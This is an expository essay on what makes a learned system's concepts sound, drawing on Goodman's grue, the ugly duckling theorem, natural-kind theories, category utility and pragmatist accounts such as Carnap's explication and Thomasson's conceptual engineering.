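# How to judge whether a learned system's concepts are sound

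## What is being judged when a learned concept is called sound?

A concept lets a person or a system treat many different things as instances of one thing and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a dog can count both a dachshund and a Great Dane as dogs and expect both to bark. Some concepts are better to think with than others. Chemists learn far more from sorting substances by element than they would from sorting them by the first letter of the town they came from. Philosophers have long argued about what makes one concept better than another, and the question now arises for machine-learning systems, which are programs that pick up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In the process, these systems learn to sort things, such as photographs by animal, shoppers by habit, or sentences by tone. Whether to rely on the sorting depends on whether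 the concepts behind it are sound, meaning good enough to reason and act with, by some stated standard.

Philosophers offer two main standards for judging concepts. One is how well a concept tracks a real division in the world. The other is how well its use succeeds within a practice, which is a shared activity with aims and ways of correcting mistakes. Neither standard is much help until we know what it applies to, because people use the word "concept" for several different things.

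### Concept, category, property, carrier

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, uses the example of a metro. A person who has the concept can tell, fairly reliably, that it applies to the London and Munich systems. The category is the set of things the concept picks out, here all metros, and in principle one could specify it by pointing at each of them without stating any condition. Two different concepts can share one category. Every triangular figure is trilateral and vice versa, but counting angles is different from counting sides, and Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, grants that for many purposes it is useful to distinguish the two concepts.

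The members of a category may share a property that explains why they behave alike. All gold atoms have 79 protons, for example, while the things in a kitchen drawer may have only their location in common. Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it exists in the world whether or not anyone finds it useful, and the chemical elements are the standard example. Every concept that sorts things has a category, even if that category is empty, so disputes are usually about whether the category corresponds to a natural kind.

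Another thing that could be judged is the physical state that carries the concept, in a brain or a computer. Pérez Carballo notes in *Conceptual Evaluation* that cognitive scientists often use "concept" for a mental representation, while he and many other philosophers use it for whatever gives such a representation its content. For machines, Freiesleben proposes a two-part test of whether part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the model meets instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. So a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer do familiar sums without it. This is a sensible test for finding a concept, but passing it has no bearing on whether the concept is any good.

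That is one case of the more general difference between having a concept and having a good one. A person can have a concept to a greater or lesser degree. A child, for example, may add positive numbers correctly but make mistakes with negative ones. But even a perfectly mastered concept can be bad. An astrologer may know exactly which birthdays make a person a Scorpio and what to infer about that person's temperament, yet those inferences are unreliable.

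The example also shows why the goodness of a concept differs from the truth of a belief, since "He is a Scorpio" can be true even if the concept is a poor one. Nelson Goodman (1984), in *Notes on the Well-Made World*, observed that a way of sorting is not a sentence and so is neither true nor false, but that a wrong way of sorting can ruin an inference whose premises are all true. A jeweller with an excellent concept of gold can also be wrong about a particular ring. This matters for machines because classifiers are usually scored by the share of their verdicts that are correct, which measures the truth of beliefs rather than the goodness of concepts.

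Pérez Carballo distinguishes the question of which concepts are good from the question of what makes them good. Two chemists may agree that "element" is a better concept than "town of origin" but disagree about why. The two standards are rival answers to the second question, so agreement about which concepts are good would not settle which standard is right. He also notes that people often judge concepts relative to a purpose, and discusses Ingo Brigandt's view that some concepts have a purpose built in. On that view, a concept that nobody used to predict patterns of inheritance would not be the classical concept of a gene.

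### Where a machine's concepts are

The labels are one place to look for what is being judged. In supervised learning, people train a system on examples they have already labelled, such as photographs tagged "leopard", "cheetah" or "elephant". The people supply the category, but the system learns its own way of applying it, which may not match what they meant. A network that separates pictures of sweaters from pictures of shoes might use the shape of the object or some quirk of how the shop photographed its stock, and it would give those pictures the same labels either way.

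A learned concept can also be a cluster that a system forms without labels. Suppose a supermarket uses a program to group loyalty-card holders by how similar their baskets are. One group buys a lot of nappies and very little wine, and someone in the marketing department names it "new parents". That name is a guess, made after the program formed the group, about what property, if any, underlies the group.

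Concepts are hardest to see inside the model. A feature is a function of the input that a model responds to, and an internal feature is one that the model encodes in its activations, the numbers its units compute between input and output. Freiesleben reviews studies that found units in text-reading networks whose activity is connected to sentiment, roughly whether the writer of a product review is pleased or annoyed, and units in image networks that become active when a picture contains wheels or grass. He is wary of claiming that single units store human concepts, because many of these units correlate only weakly with the concept researchers assigned to them and do not play that concept's role in the model's predictions. He concludes that networks probably learn some concepts that people have and some that people lack. The activity that encodes a concept may therefore be spread over many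 units, and people may have no word for the concept.

### Green, grue and a thousand emeralds

An obvious proposal is that a concept is sound if it fits the data. Goodman's best-known example shows why this can't be enough.

A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2030, and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. A stone doesn't have to change colour to be grue. If jewellers have examined a thousand emeralds, all before that date, and every one was green, then every one was also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit all thousand cases. But if a miner digs up an emerald in 2031 that nobody has seen before, the first hypothesis implies that it is green, and the second implies that it is blue.

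Examining more green emeralds before t would not help, since each would fit both hypotheses. The standard precaution in machine learning, testing the system on examples held back from training, would not help either. If all the examples date from before t, a system that had learned "grue" would get a perfect score on the held-back stones too.

Goodman found that "grue" can't be ruled out by the common objections that it mentions a date and combines two ordinary colours, as Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. A thing is "bleen", the reverse of "grue", if someone examines it before t and finds it blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". To that speaker, "green" is the word that mentions a date and combines two colours. The definitions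 are symmetrical, so their form gives no reason to prefer one pair of words over the other.

Goodman called categories like "green", but not "grue", projectible, meaning that their observed members are a reliable guide to their unobserved ones. Buckner remarks that this only names the solution, because we still need an independent account of which categories are projectible. Goodman appealed to entrenchment in past practice, and W. V. Quine appealed to the way evolution has shaped human senses.

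This is a practical problem for machine learning. Neural networks often have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and Freiesleben notes that infinitely many models then fit the training data perfectly but go wrong elsewhere. Each of these models is like "grue". More fundamentally, he points out that the theory of supervised learning defines a best possible predictor for a given way of scoring errors, but determines its output only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. If all the examples come from before t, the theory doesn't determine what even a flawless learner should predict for 2031.

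### The ugly duckling

Under the information theorist Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem (1969), an ugly duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as one swan resembles another, if every way of grouping things counts equally. This undermines the attempt to reject "grue" on the grounds that green things resemble one another and grue things do not. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe 1986) treats the theorem and Goodman's emerald as two cases of a single kind of relativity, which has its source in logic and language.

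Suppose birds come in four types: large white, small white, large grey and small grey. A category is any selection from these types. Each type is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible categories, including the one that contains everything and the one that contains nothing. The large white and small white birds share every category that includes both. The two grey types can each be in or out, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such categories. The large white and small grey birds differ in both size and colour, but they also share exactly 4 categories, as does every other pair, because the remaining two types can always be in or out.

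Blumson gives the general form. With n types there are 2ⁿ categories. Any two types share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, another 2ⁿ⁻² contain only the first type, and another 2ⁿ⁻² contain only the second. If resemblance is the number of categories that contain both types divided by the number that contain at least one, then it is one third for every pair and every finite n. With four types, for example, it is 4/12.

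Most of the sixteen categories seem irrelevant to resemblance. Nobody thinks that "large white or small grey" is a respect in which two birds are alike. Blumson tries several principled ways of excluding such categories and finds that they fail. One is to admit only categories that have at least one actual member. If there happen to be no small grey birds, this removes two categories and leaves fourteen, but the large white and small white birds still share four, and their resemblance is still one third. Another is to admit only complete descriptions, such as "large and white". Then no two types share a category, so the resemblance between any two types is zero.

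The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a middle position that allows "and" but forbids "or". If being white and being large are both real properties of a bird, then so is being white and large, but no real property is an either-or of two others. Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that this position fails too. Being white is logically equivalent to being either white or both white and large, so it counts as a forbidden either-or under Armstrong's rule. Repeating the argument leaves each thing with at most one property, and all resemblances between different things are zero again. The proof relies on treating logically equivalent descriptions as one property, which Armstrong accepted.

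Keeping all sixteen categories and giving them different weights works better. In the table, the second column weights all the categories equally. The other two columns give weight only to "white", "grey", "large" and "small". One counts colour three times as much as size, and the other does the reverse.

| Pair of types | All 16 equal | Colour 3, size 1 | Colour 1, size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| large white, small white | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
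| large white, large grey | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| large white, small grey | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Once the categories are weighted, there are facts about which birds are alike, but reversing the weights reverses those facts. Blumson points out that weighting categories is at least as good as throwing some out, since throwing one out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

Every learning system has such weights. In clustering, they are part of the chosen measure of similarity. In supervised learning, some of them are in the rule for scoring errors. Freiesleben notes that one engineer may penalise a system less for calling a leopard a cheetah than for calling it an elephant, while another penalises every mistake equally. The design of the network also makes it favour some patterns over others before it has seen any examples. A system could not generalise without some weighting, so this is not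 a defect. But it makes the system's concepts depend partly on something besides its data, which raises the question of what would make one weighting better than another.

### Two answers about the weights

According to Blumson, philosophers who accept weights disagree about what the weights measure. Goodman took them to be degrees of importance, which depend on people and their interests, while David Lewis took them to be degrees of naturalness, which don't. The arithmetic is the same either way, much as the rules of probability are the same whether one is measuring confidence or objective chance. The two standards for concepts also differ in whether they depend on people and their interests.

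On the representationalist standard, the right weights come from the world. A concept is good to the extent that it tracks a real property or natural kind, so "green" beats "grue" because green things genuinely have something in common and grue things do not. A learner with different interests, or none, would still be making a mistake if it sorted emeralds by "grue". (Writers on neural networks also use "representationalist" for views about whether networks contain representations at all. In what follows the word names only this view about what makes concepts good.)

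On the pragmatist standard, the right weights depend on what people use the concept for, and without any practice no weighting would be right or wrong. A concept is good to the extent that its use succeeds within a practice that has aims and norms. On this view, "green" is better than "grue" because people who sort and predict with "green" achieve their aims and can correct one another's mistakes.

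## What would it take for a concept to track a natural kind?

If the right weights come from the world, people need some way of finding them. Quine thought that evolution had, to some extent, built them into us. In *Natural Kinds* (1969) he pointed out that a child must find some things more alike than others before learning anything, because a child who found all things equally alike could never work out what "yellow" covers. Some of our standards of similarity must therefore be inborn. Creatures whose standards led them to bad predictions tended to die before they had offspring, so we should expect the survivors' standards to fit the world fairly well.

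Quine knew that this explanation has limits. Selection fitted our senses to our ancestors' needs. Colour is striking to us because it helped them find food, but it matters little in physics. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, yet zoologists group it with the kangaroo. Quine accepted that he was using biology, which rests on induction, to explain why induction works. He didn't mind, because he saw philosophy as part of science and not as something that had to justify science from outside.

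The argument doesn't help with "grue". Selection has acted only on past behavior, and before 2030 a forager who sorted berries by "grue" would have picked the same ones as a forager who sorted by "green". The argument also gives no reason to trust a machine's sense of similarity, except where the machine learned it from people. To judge whether a concept tracks a natural kind, we need an account of what natural kinds are.

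### Essences

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the idea that a natural kind has an essence, a hidden nature that all its members share. Water's essence would be its molecular structure, H2O, and gold's would be the 79 protons in each atom. *Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2015) separates two claims in this theory. The first is that a kind word refers to whatever has the hidden nature, not to whatever fits the usual description, so people who thought gold was a compound were still talking about gold. The second is that the essence explains why the kind's observable properties occur together. Gold is dense, yellow and slow to tarnish because of the structure of its atoms, which is why a chemist can test one sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

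On a strict test, a concept tracks a natural kind if all the things it picks out share a hidden nature that nothing else has, and that nature explains their other similarities. "Gold" passes this test, but "jade" fails because jewellers use the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in chemical composition, and the density of one is a poor guide to the density of the other.

But the test also rules out concepts that biologists rely on every day. Slater notes that species don't seem to have any internal property that could serve as an essence. Even the everyday concept of water does badly on it. The psychologist Barbara Malt found in 1994 that adults count sewer water as water but not tea, although they believe tea contains more H2O.

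### Clusters, with and without a mechanism

Richard Boyd proposed a looser account for cases like species. On his view, a kind is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together, along with the mechanisms that keep them together. No single property is required. Most robins have red breasts, sing and build nests, but a robin that can't sing is still a robin. Interbreeding, shared development and similar environmental pressures keep most robins alike. Ward (2023) argues in *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds* that the Victorian philosopher William Whewell thought of kinds as clusters before Boyd did, holding that similarity unites kinds, that many kinds have no essence, and that there are gaps between them.

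On Boyd's test, a concept tracks a natural kind if its members share a cluster of properties and some mechanism causes those properties to occur together. The mechanism is supposed to explain why the category is projectible, meaning that what we learn about some members can be extended to others. Metals, for example, conduct heat and electricity, bend without breaking, and shine, and free electrons help explain these properties. Someone who knows about the electrons has a reason to expect other metals to behave similarly.

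One reason to require a mechanism is that a pattern without one may be a coincidence. If a fair roulette wheel lands on red fifty times in a row, nobody should conclude that the next spin will be red, because nothing about the wheel is producing the reds. Christopher Peacocke used this case to argue that a sound induction needs some condition that explains the regularity. Slater disagrees. He thinks the pattern only needs to be stable, and that a mechanism is one way of making it stable.

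Slater argues that a mechanism isn't enough, because mechanisms can themselves be unreliable. The thermostat in his guest room keeps the temperature steady only while it has power, so if the wiring is bad, having a thermostat doesn't guarantee a steady temperature. He also takes from Carl Craver the worry that appealing to mechanisms may lead to a regress. Liver cells in two different people are presumably of one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains them. But then we need to know what makes two mechanisms the same kind, and if the answer is another mechanism, the same question arises about that one.

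Slater also argues that a mechanism isn't necessary. An up quark always has the same charge, mass and spin, and perhaps that is simply a law of nature with no mechanism behind it. Two species of fruit fly that can't interbreed may still resemble each other closely because they inherited the same traits and nothing has disrupted them since. Inheritance is also imperfect enough to let species drift apart, so counting it as a stabilising mechanism only when traits happen to stay the same would make the requirement for a mechanism trivial.

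Slater calls his replacement cliquish stability. Properties form a clique when having a few of them makes it probable that a thing has the rest, just as seeing three of five inseparable friends at the shops is a good sign that the other two are nearby. For the clique to be stable, this must also hold under changes in circumstances, but only those that matter to the inquiry. Slater borrows an example from Marc Lange, who reports a belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American ancestry have blood type O or A. This would have been false if a few different people had crossed from Siberia thousands of years ago. But an emergency doctor can ignore that possibility, since it doesn't affect anything that might happen in the ambulance.

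The price is that a category can be a kind for medicine and not for evolutionary biology. Slater accepts this. Once the aims of a science are fixed, he says, its practitioners can still be wrong about whether the properties cluster stably, so nobody can create a kind just by wanting one. Still, a representationalist who hoped to leave human interests out of the matter altogether won't be satisfied. (Laura Franklin-Hall's theory and the grounded functionality account give those interests a larger role.)

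Muhammad Ali Khalidi agrees with Boyd that causes matter to kinds, but he doesn't require them to hold a cluster of properties steady. He describes kinds as nodes in causal networks, meaning properties, or small groups of properties, from which many other properties follow. Having 79 protons is a node because it fixes how an atom's electrons are arranged, which affects gold's colour and how it reacts with acids. Being both round and green, as some apples and tennis balls are, is not a node because very little else follows from it. So Khalidi's test for a concept is whether it picks out a node. A reliable correlation with no causal connection behind it could pass Slater's test but fail Khalidi's.

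### What makes a state about one kind

A kind may exist without a given concept being about it. Slater doubts that his theory can explain how words refer to kinds, and the same problem arises in explaining how a state in a brain or a computer can be about horses, for example.

Any account of what a concept tracks has to allow for mistakes, so a concept can't be about everything that causes it. Suppose a person's concept of a horse is usually caused by horses, but sometimes by a cow on a dark night. If the concept were about whatever causes it, it would be about horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights, and the person who takes a cow for a horse would be making no mistake.

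Ruth Millikan's solution appeals to function and explains function by selection. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function. Things of a kind can share a function even if most of them fail at it, as most sperm fail to fertilize an egg.

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, and a state in its visual system triggers the snap. Earlier frogs benefited from such states because the small dark things were often flies, and the flies were food. According to Millikan, the state is about whatever had to be present for the systems that used it to do their job. The frog's stomach needed food, so the state is about food. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past it, the state has misrepresented the pellet as food.

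Karen Neander reached a different verdict about the same frog. She holds that its state is about small, dark, moving things, because its visual system evolved to respond to them. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. The disagreement matters for learned systems because training also selects, keeping some responses and discarding others. A network might learn to label shoes from photographs in which every shoe stood on a grey background, and respond only to the grey. One could follow Millikan and say that its state is about shoes, because the response survived training only insofar as there was a shoe in the picture, or follow Neander and say that it is about grey backgrounds. If the network then fails to respond to a shoe on a red carpet, it is wrong on Millikan's account but right on Neander's, since there is no grey. An engineer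 who asks whether the network "has the concept of a shoe" may therefore get either answer, depending on the theory of content.

A concept also needs more than a definite subject to be good. A state could have the function of tracking jade, and inferences from one piece of jade to another would still go wrong. Millikan therefore also sets a condition on the kind itself. In a passage Slater quotes, she says a concept useful for induction should attach to "properties correlated for a good reason".

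### Measuring a cluster

The cluster theories suggest that we should be able to measure how good a category is. If its members share a cluster of properties, learning that something is a member should make that thing's properties easier to guess. *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories* (Gluck and Corter, 1985) defines a measure of this improvement, called category utility.

They imagine a guessing game. Someone has to guess the features of an unseen thing, and guesses each possibility as often as it occurs. If half of all animals in the game have feathers, the player says "feathers" half the time. A value with probability P is then guessed correctly with probability P × P, since the player must say it and it must also be true. Category utility is the improvement in the player's score from learning the category. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, write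 it for a single category c as

CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

P(c) is the share of all things that belong to c, P(f) is the share of all things with the feature value f, and P(f | c) is the share of c's members with that value. The sum runs over every value of every feature.

A cat, a dog, a horse and a sheep are mammals, and all four have hair, bear live young and have four legs. A crow, a duck, a robin and a sparrow are birds, and all four have feathers, lay eggs and have two legs.

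A player who knows nothing about the animal guesses each feature correctly with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, and so gets 1.5 of the three right on average. A player who learns whether the animal is a bird or a mammal gets all three right. The gain is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Since each group contains half the animals, the formula gives each group ½ × 1.5 = 0.75.

An alphabetical split puts the cat, crow, dog and duck in one group and the rest in the other. Each group contains two birds and two mammals. Learning an animal's group leaves every feature at fifty-fifty, so the player still gets 1.5 right on average and the score is 0.

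*Improving Inference Through Conceptual Clustering* (Fisher, 1987) scores a whole split by dividing the total gain by the number of groups, which also gives 0.75 and 0. Gluck and Corter's original score for a split omits this division and would give 1.5 for birds and mammals. The table uses Fisher's version and adds other groupings of the same animals.

| Grouping | Features guessed right, out of 3 | Gain | Score |
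|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Birds and mammals | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| The same, with the cat and crow swapped | 1.875 | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| Alphabetical halves | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Each animal on its own | 3 | 1.5 | 0.19 |

Putting two animals in the wrong groups removes three quarters of the value. The bottom row shows why the division matters. Eight groups of one allow perfect guesses, but so do two groups of four, with only two labels to learn instead of eight.

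Older measures favoured categories that were too broad or too narrow. One was the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some feature. As Corter and Gluck explain, this always favours the broadest category, because a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The reverse measure, the probability of the feature given the category, tends to favour the narrowest, since a robin is more likely to fly than a bird is. People prefer categories between these extremes. Shown a picture of a chair, most will call it a chair, not furniture or a kitchen chair.

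Gluck and Corter checked their measure, category utility, against an experiment by Joachim Hoffmann and Michael Ziessler, who had taught people names for invented objects at three levels of generality. People were quickest with the most general names in one set of objects, the middle names in another and the most specific names in a third. Category utility, calculated for the splits that the categories produce, ranked the levels correctly in all three sets. The product of the two older probabilities picked the most general level every time. In later work along these lines, *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) reports that its theory explains people's behaviour in several classic experiments at least as well as earlier models do.

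This is decent evidence that people favour categories that help them predict, but it doesn't show that those categories are natural kinds. The score depends on which features someone chose to list, and the ugly duckling theorem has already shown how much that choice can matter. Suppose we had described the same eight animals by whether their names start with a letter before H, whether their names have fewer than five letters, and which of two filing drawers, A–G or H–Z, holds their records. Then the alphabetical split would score 0.75 and the split into birds and mammals 0.

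The score also depends on the population. "Bird" scores 0.75 among these eight animals and zero in an aviary, where everyone already knows that the next animal will be a bird. Gluck and Corter count this as an advantage, since people do find different categories useful in different settings. But whether birds are a natural kind presumably doesn't depend on which animals are in the sample. And in any collection of stones that jewellers examined before 2030, "green" and "grue" have the same members and therefore the same score. Category utility measures how well properties cluster in the cases at hand. Counting those cases isn't enough to tell whether the cluster would survive a change of circumstances, which is what Slater cares about.

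### Are better concepts just more natural ones?

A representationalist might hope to take the list of features from metaphysics instead of choosing it. David Lewis held that a few properties, of the sort fundamental physics aims to discover, are perfectly natural, and that sharing them makes things genuinely alike. Other properties are natural to some degree, which he suggested in passing might depend on how briefly they can be defined in perfectly natural terms. Theodore Sider extended the idea to logical vocabulary, so that "and" or "there is" could also match the world's structure well or badly. The representationalist would then judge a concept by the naturalness of the property it represents.

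Pérez Carballo thinks that what he calls the simple hypothesis is wrong. On this hypothesis, one concept is better than another for the purposes of inquiry because the property behind it is more natural. He grants, for the sake of argument, that some properties are more natural than others, and he sees why the hypothesis appeals. It correctly ranks "green" above "grue", and philosophers who already use naturalness to explain laws of nature could also use it to explain what makes a concept good.

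He first complains that if the most natural properties belong to fundamental physics, then the concepts of physics are better than those of psychology. That may be true in some respects, but it is hard to believe in every respect, since "fear" explains why a crowd ran for the exits and "electron" does not. A defender can reply that chemistry, biology and psychology also have perfectly natural properties of their own. Jonathan Schaffer describes a view like this, on which minds and mountains are as basic as muons. This reply rescues psychology, but it gives up what made Lewis's version so economical, the idea that a few fundamental properties fix the naturalness of everything else.

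Lewis's suggestion that properties with shorter definitions are more natural seems to give absurd results when used to judge concepts. Pain presumably occurs in creatures with quite different bodies, so a definition of it in physical terms would be a long list: this state in mammals, or that state in octopuses, or some other state in a being made of silicon. "Pain in carbon-based beings" has a shorter definition because it leaves out the silicon beings, so it would count as more natural than "pain" and therefore as the better concept. But leaving them out doesn't help someone who wants to know why creatures in pain avoid whatever hurt them. Pérez Carballo borrows a chemical example from Ned Hall, in which "methane" is easier to define than "saturated hydrocarbon", the large family of compounds that includes it, but less useful to a chemist.

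The defender of the simple hypothesis can start from similarity instead of definitions, and say that a property is more natural the more alike its two least similar instances are. Pérez Carballo allows that this may avoid some of the difficulties, but it doesn't avoid the one about pain. Removing members from a category can never make its two least similar members less alike, so a narrower category always counts as at least as natural as the broader one that contains it. "Pain in carbon-based beings" still counts as more natural than "pain" if the silicon cases were the least like the others. Category utility avoids this result because it multiplies by P(c), which lowers the score of categories that rarely apply. But category utility is defined by how well someone can guess, and the simple hypothesis is supposed to explain the value of concepts without mentioning anyone's knowledge.

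Pérez Carballo also thinks that the hypothesis neglects which facts need explaining. If three strangers win the three prizes in a raffle at the town fair, nobody will look for an explanation. If the winners are three sisters who came together, people will want one. Good concepts should help explain the facts that need explaining, and which facts those are seems to depend on what we already know and expect.

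A defender could try to find an objective difference between the two raffles. Pérez Carballo considers the suggestion, based on a remark by Cian Dorr, that a fact calls for explanation if, given that it happened, it probably has a good explanation. Three sisters winning probably does (someone may have rigged the draw), and the probabilities involved might be objective. But even if this works, it doesn't connect the need for explanation to naturalness. A perfectly natural property could never help to explain anything that calls for explanation, and the concept of it would then lack the usefulness that its naturalness was supposed to account for.

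The hypothesis also assumes that each good concept tracks a single property, and "hardness" is a counterexample. Engineers measure hardness in several ways, such as scratching a material or pressing a steel ball into it, and two tests can give opposite rankings of the same two steels. Pérez Carballo argues that "hardness" is still one concept, rather than several that share a word as river banks and savings banks do, because engineers talk seriously about different kinds of hardness, while people would say "two kinds of bank" only as a joke. The concept is useful partly because it lets people switch tests to suit the material.

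His example of a surface is even stronger. To predict how a crack will spread through a piece of metal, engineers may model individual atoms near the crack and treat the rest of the surface as a smooth, continuous sheet. No real object has the property of being perfectly smooth, but the concept still helps explain how the crack spreads. A defender who replies that talk of smooth surfaces is strictly false, and that only the atomic concept counts, hasn't explained why the smooth one is useful in inquiry, which is what the hypothesis was meant to explain.

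Mathematics raises a similar problem. A game without draws is "determined" if one player has a strategy that wins whatever the other does. This concept turned out to connect distant parts of set theory, and mathematicians extrapolate from the cases they have checked to cases they haven't, so it seems about as projectible as "metal". But free electrons help to explain why "metal" is projectible, and no causal mechanism could explain a fact about infinite games. Perhaps mathematical properties have a separate kind of naturalness, but Pérez Carballo says that nobody has yet explained how it would make a concept fruitful.

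He doesn't claim that any of these objections is decisive, and he has no rival theory to the simple hypothesis. He thinks philosophers may have to say more about what concepts are, beyond pairing each one with a property, before they can explain why some concepts are better than others. He also leaves open that a more complicated theory based only on properties could succeed, perhaps one that matches a concept to a family of related natural properties. But the simple hypothesis was attractive mainly because it was simple. If a theory has to be complicated anyway, he sees no reason to prefer one that leaves out the people who use the concepts, with their limited minds and the particular things they are trying to find out.

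## When does successful use show that a concept is good?

Pragmatists start with the people who use a concept and what they are trying to do. John Dewey, in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), treated concepts as tools and thought we should judge them by how well they work. He observed that a woodworker, an orchardist and an artist would each group a cherry tree with different things, and each grouping can be sound given its user's purpose. Dewey didn't think this made classification a matter of taste. A cabinetmaker who sorted timber by the colour of the tree's blossom would find it harder to make cabinets.

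"Success" is vague. It could mean that a concept helps people achieve an aim, that they have long used it to predict accurately, or that they use it correctly by their shared norms. A concept can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. For example, astrologers may agree perfectly about who is a Scorpio and correct each other's mistakes, but still be unable to predict anyone's temperament.

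### Success at an aim

Rudolf Carnap gave the most detailed account of concepts as tools in science. His method, explication, replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) sets out Carnap's four requirements for the replacement. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one to take its place where that matters, and it must be more exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that scientists can use it to state many laws or generalisations. It should also be simple, but this only decides between candidates that already do well on the other three requirements.

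One of Carnap's examples is the move from "warm" to "temperature". People first judged warmth by touch, which can mislead. On a frosty morning an iron railing feels colder than a wooden fence, though a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The two concepts therefore differ in some cases, but the thing that feels warmer usually does have the higher temperature, so they are similar enough. Thermometers make the new concept exact. It is fruitful because it appears in laws about how gases expand, where "feels warm" could not replace it. The rules for using it are also fairly simple.

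Carnap's example of fish shows how his four requirements can conflict. The everyday concept once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes them. The new concept is less similar to the old one than it could have been, but zoologists accepted it because it served their research better. Carnap treated all four requirements as matters of degree but gave no formula for trading one against another. Fishmongers didn't need the new concept, because the old one worked well for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, concludes that no replacement is the "correct" one, only more or less suitable for a purpose.

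P. F. Strawson objected that this method changes the subject. If someone is puzzled by an everyday concept, a scientist who offers a different one hasn't answered their question. Carnap replied that many such puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a more exact language may show that there was never a real problem. He may be right about some puzzles, but his reply doesn't help someone whose original question made sense.

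A better reply is that two concepts can be about the same subject if they serve the same function. Isaac (2021), in *Which Concept of Concept for Conceptual Engineering?*, reworks Carnap's requirements to put fruitfulness first and takes similarity to mean that the new concept continues the old one's function. Thomasson, in *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics*, applies the same idea to marriage. Suppose that one function of the concept is to pick out close relationships that deserve a special legal status. Extending the concept to same-sex couples changed which couples counted as married, but on this view the extended concept served that function better and was still about the same subject.

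In *Natural Kinds and Concepts*, Brigandt uses a similar idea to explain why scientists are sometimes right to redefine their terms. He distinguishes what a concept refers to, which inferences it supports, and its epistemic goal, meaning the kind of knowledge a scientific community uses it to get. A redefinition is rational if the new inferences meet the goal better than the old ones.

His main case is homology, the relation between a human arm, a dolphin's flipper and a bat's wing. Long before Darwin, anatomists used the concept to describe many species in one set of terms and to classify them. Some explained the correspondence by shared laws of development, others by an abstract body plan. After Darwin, biologists redefined homologous structures as those that descend from one structure in a common ancestor. The definition changed a great deal, but the goals of description and classification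 stayed the same. Biologists could now settle disputes about particular bones that the old definitions had left open. They could also explain why someone classifying animals should compare a bat's wing with a human arm and not with a beetle's wing, which is also used for flight but has a different origin.

Goals can also differ within one science. According to Brigandt, a single stretch of DNA can give rise to many products, and several separate stretches can contribute to one product. Biologists interested in proteins may therefore count the genes in a region differently from those interested in RNA, and both counts can be legitimate. He still thinks that whether a concept meets its goal depends on how the world is. Biologists can choose what they want to explain, but their choice doesn't ensure that a given way of counting genes will explain it.

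Thomasson extends this approach to concepts outside science. Her method is to find out what a concept does for people, then decide what it should do given their goals, and only then redesign it. She uses her child's nut allergy to show that the method doesn't make good concepts arbitrary. The category of all things that people call "nuts" includes coconuts, nutmeg and doughnuts, and leaves out cashews and almonds. Unlike that category, "tree nut" predicts which foods could kill the child. Thomasson concludes that "tree nut" is objectively better for that purpose, and that nobody needs a further theory about the structure of reality to see why. She likewise says that "green" serves prediction and "grue" doesn't. But "grue" has served prediction just as well so far, so someone who prefers "green" has to explain why it will do better from 2030.

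Herman Cappelen doubts that concepts have functions. "Salmon" is useful for talking about salmon, he says, and beyond that people use it in all sorts of ways. Thomasson answers that people also use forks in all sorts of ways, and forks still have a function. To find a concept's function, she suggests asking what people could do less well without it. She counts what a concept now contributes to the rest of people's thinking as a function. She also counts the earlier effects that explain why people kept the concept, which is what Millikan means by "function".

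Matthieu Queloz looks for a concept's function in its origins. Misak (2024) explains in *The Standards Problem in Conceptual Engineering* that Queloz tells partly fictional, partly historical stories about the practical problem that might have led people to form the concept. One of his sources is Edward Craig's account of knowledge. In any community, people need to find out things they can't check for themselves, such as whether the river has flooded the next valley, so they need a way to pick out good informants, and "she knows" does that. Queloz thinks that if the problem disappears or changes, the concept should change too.

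### Whose aims count?

All of these accounts judge a concept by how well it serves an aim, and people have different aims. Thomasson discusses the concept of death, which doctors use to decide when to stop treatment, families to decide when to arrange a funeral, and insurers to decide when to pay survivors' benefits. Some doctors proposed redefining death so that surgeons could remove organs sooner, when transplants are more likely to succeed. Bernard Gert and two colleagues, whose work Thomasson draws on, replied that these doctors had noticed only the medical uses of the word. A definition that helps surgeons may cause serious trouble for people who use the word for other purposes.

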